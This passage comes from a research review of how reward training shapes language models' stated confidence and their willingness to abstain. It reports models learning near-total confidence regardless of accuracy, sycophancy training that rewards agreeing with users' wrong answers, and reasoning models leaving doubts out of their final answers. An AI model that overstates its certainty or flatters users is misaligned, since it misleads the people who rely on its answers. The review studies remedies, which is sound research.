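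Another of their training runs shows the reward's effect more clearly. They kept the ordinary reward model, which favours high confidence ratings whatever the quality of the response, but on some of the training prompts they told the assistant to state its confidence, so the reward could act directly on the stated number. The table gives the results for Llama 3 when it answered without writing out its reasoning. In the last column, 0.5 means the model's confidence was no higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones.

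| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | ROC-AUC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 10.5% | 89.5 points | 0.50 |
| Science | 90.4% | 9.6 points | 0.50 |
| Common sense | 77.5% | 22.2 points | 0.51 |
| Popular misconceptions | 44.1% | 54.8 points | 0.52 |
| Counting objects | 50.3% | 49.7 points | 0.50 |
| Professional knowledge | 50.1% | 49.5 points | 0.50 |

Accuracy and calibration error add up to almost exactly 100 in every row, which is very hard to explain unless the model claimed nearly full confidence on nearly every answer. A fixed preference should teach this constant confidence, which appeared whether the model was right 10% of the time or 90%.

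In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to damage Qwen3-8B's calibration by training it to agree with users who are wrong. The model earned +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. Hedging earned more than contradiction but less than agreement, so a model that fully learned this reward would never hedge.

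Sycophancy training barely affected calibration. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for a version trained on ordinary correct answers and 0.103 for the sycophantic version. The difference between the original and sycophantic models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not show the "collapse" in the paper's title. Sahoo suggests that the original model resisted the training, and notes that it had corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts, but three prompts are too few to settle the matter.

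Sahoo then fitted a correction to the models' probabilities using 200 separate questions. He concludes that the sycophancy training had a lasting effect, because the corrected sycophantic model had an error of 0.042, against 0.037 for the model trained on correct answers. But the corrected original model had an error of 0.060, so the sycophantic model ended up better calibrated than the model it came from. The experiment measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to options A to D, not from its wording, and a model can learn to sound surer in conversation while those probabilities hardly change.

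### Questions that have no answer

Abstention is easiest to measure on questions that nobody could answer as written. *AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 of these, mixed with answerable ones. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer and some leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks for the dose of a drug prescribed per kilogram.

None of the 20 models tested, which included GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, abstained reliably across the datasets. Model size made almost no difference, and Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often.

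The study's most useful evidence about rewards comes from Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. The first stage taught it to imitate good responses, the second used preference pairs, and the third rewarded only answers that a program could verify as correct. Abstention on unanswerable questions mostly rose during the first two stages and fell in the third. So preference training does not necessarily teach a model to stop abstaining, and the decline under the right-or-wrong reward is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument. The exception was questions with missing facts, on which abstention dropped sharply in the first stage. The researchers tentatively attribute this drop to a lack of such questions in the training data.

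Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, were worse at abstaining than the models they were built from, with abstention 24% lower on average. This figure comes from two models, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, and both learned mostly by imitating written reasoning, so it is weaker evidence about rewards than the Tülu 3 result. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but left its abstention the same or lower. Its reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, which suggests that the model had at least some of the information it needed to abstain.

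*AbstentionBench* has two weaknesses here. Its judge, a small Llama model, was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, and it tested only models from 2025 or earlier. But *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about things that don't exist, notes that later research agrees with the finding on reasoning models. The title of *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that rewarding shorter reasoning could be one remedy.

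*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading models on 2,079 questions that combine text and images. With ordinary instructions, the models answered nearly all the unanswerable questions. A strongly worded instruction to abstain raised the measure of correct abstention from 1% to 41%. The researchers conclude that the models have signs of uncertainty but suppress them. However, a strong instruction can also make a model abstain more on all questions, including answerable ones. The study also found that checking answers with several models improved abstention but lowered accuracy.

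Guan and colleagues found a similar pattern on Countdown in newer open models. Almost none declined a puzzle without being invited to, however often they failed. When the instructions invited them to decline, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B did so more often, but gpt-oss-120b still did not.

### Making the reward depend on correctness

Leng and colleagues propose two ways to stop a reward model from teaching constant confidence. In the first, they retrain the reward model on pairs of responses in which annotators chose one and rejected the other. Each response appears once with a high confidence rating and once with a low one, and the reward model learns to prefer the high rating on the chosen response and the low rating on the rejected one. They call training with this reward model PPO-M.

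The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It removes the confidence rating from the response, scores what is left and then adjusts the score:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(s − ½),

where r̂ is the score without the rating, m is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The formula simplifies to r = m + 2s(r̂ − m). A response that claims no confidence earns the average, however good or bad it is, and full confidence doubles its distance from the average.

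| Llama 3 8B, answering directly | School mathematics | Science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12% / 86 / 0.52 | 87% / 9 / 0.61 | 72% / 21 / 0.59 |
| Ordinary preference training | 11% / 88 / 0.50 | 91% / 7 / 0.65 | 76% / 17 / 0.58 |
| PPO-M | 12% / 84 / 0.57 | 90% / 3 / 0.61 | 77% / 12 / 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 10% / 80 / 0.53 | 91% / 3 / 0.59 | 77% / 5 / 0.58 |

Each cell gives accuracy, calibration error in points and the ROC-AUC of stated confidence. Both methods reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy, and scores on two tests of general conversation stayed close to those from ordinary training. But the ROC-AUC barely improved on mathematics and fell on science. The assistants had learned to lower their confidence closer to their average accuracy, without getting much better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. On mathematics,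 the PPO-C model was still about 80 points too confident.

The PPO-C formula helps explain this. Like the score that adds or subtracts q points, it is linear in the stated confidence, so in theory the assistant scores highest by stating either the minimum or maximum confidence. The formula also compares each response with an average over many questions. Human preferences only determine the difference in reward between two responses to the same question, so a reward model may score every response to one kind of question higher than every response to another. An assistant could then learn to sound confident on the kinds of question that score well.

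Fein and colleagues use a method they call mechanistic reward shaping to correct a reward model after training. They give the model many pairs of answers that differ only in a hedge and record its internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of each answer. The average difference between the internal states for the hedged and plain versions gives a direction that represents hedging. They then remove the part of the internal state along that direction before the model computes a score.

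After this correction, all five reward models preferred the plain version of an answer when they had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and the hedged version when they had ranked the wrong answer higher. This is close to the behavior implied by the hedging threshold. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

The same method was less reliable when confidence was stated as "low", "medium" or "high". The table gives the correlation between the confidence each reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer, for different strengths of correction.

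| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength | One and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Removing the direction at full strength more than doubled the correlation for the two Skywork models built on Qwen but cut it by more than half for the two models built on Llama. In the Llama models, the direction apparently held useful information about correctness as well as a bias, and removing it eliminated both. A developer would need questions with known answers to choose how much of the direction to remove.

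Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant with the corrected scores for uncertainty. If someone did, the assistant would learn to hedge where the reward model tends to be wrong, which may not be where the assistant itself is wrong. A strong assistant trained by a weak reward model could hedge answers it knows well.

Guan and colleagues trained assistants with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. This is negative marking with k = 1, so refusing earns a higher expected reward when the chance of success is below one half. The table gives the results on Countdown. Its last column is the share of failures in which the model answered wrongly instead of refusing.

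| Training | 8B: correct | 8B: declined | 8B: wrong, among failures | 14B: correct | 14B: declined | 14B: wrong, among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 14% | 66% | 63% | 8% | 79% |
| Refusal scores the same as a wrong answer | 64% | 0.3% | 99% | 56% | 2% | 95% |
| Refusal scores 0 | 63% | 0.5% | 99% | 68% | 25% | 23% |
| Refusal scores 0, with added refusals | 61% | 37% | 7% | 67% | 33% | 1% |

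The better reward did not help the smaller model. Even when the score for a refusal was raised to 0.5, which moves the threshold to 0.75, 98% of the model's failures were still wrong answers rather than refusals. Guan and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of refusals, since training can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the smaller model declined 14% of the puzzles before training, while the larger model, which did learn from the same reward, declined 8%.

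To fix this, they added refusals to the training data. Whenever an attempt failed, they kept the reasoning, replaced the final answer with an apology and a summary of what the model had tried, and scored the result 0. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the same puzzle, so the model doesn't learn to give up on everything. If 12 of 16 attempts fail, the 12 added refusals bring the average to −0.29, and a refusal scores above average. If only 4 fail, the average is 0.4 and a refusal scores below it. The method therefore keeps the threshold for refusing at one half.

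The smaller model also declined more often on Sudoku, which it hadn't trained on, and its accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, its accuracy fell from 59.9% to 58.3%. Wrong answers fell from about 40% to about 23%, judging by the reliability score that Guan and colleagues report, which gives half a point for a refusal. They trained only on Countdown, where a program can check every solution, but most requests to an assistant can't be checked that way.

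*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) also trains a model to say "I don't know", in a fixed wording that a program can detect. It tests the model on 8,220 questions from *AbstentionBench*, 45% of them unanswerable, so a model that always abstains would fail more than half of the questions.

### When one correction causes another problem

Removing one bias from a reward model can unintentionally make an assistant's confidence worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a Skywork reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in a response to discourage long-winded answers. They did four runs each with λ at 0, 4 and 8.

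The length penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the assistant express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A reward model relies on several imperfect signs of quality, such as length and a confident tone, and when a developer removes one, training optimizes the others more strongly.

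The length penalty may be a simpler explanation for part of the result, because a hedge adds words and so receives a fixed penalty. With λ at 4, a ten-token hedge would lose 0.4 points. At the experiment's β of 0.02, that loss is enough in theory to eliminate the hedge almost completely. Testing a length penalty that ignores expressions of uncertainty would show how much of the effect this explains.

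Developers could easily miss the problem because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on such a set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response. A developer can tell them apart by training an assistant with the corrected reward and measuring several traits of its responses, including length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported measurements to do this.

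The same doubt applies to the remedies for overconfidence. Leng and colleagues trained assistants and checked their accuracy and conversational quality, but their main results don't show whether the assistants became more sycophantic. Fein and colleagues tested their length correction by having reward models choose among 64 candidate responses, which is closer to real training than using a fixed set of pairs. However, they tested their uncertainty correction only on existing responses.
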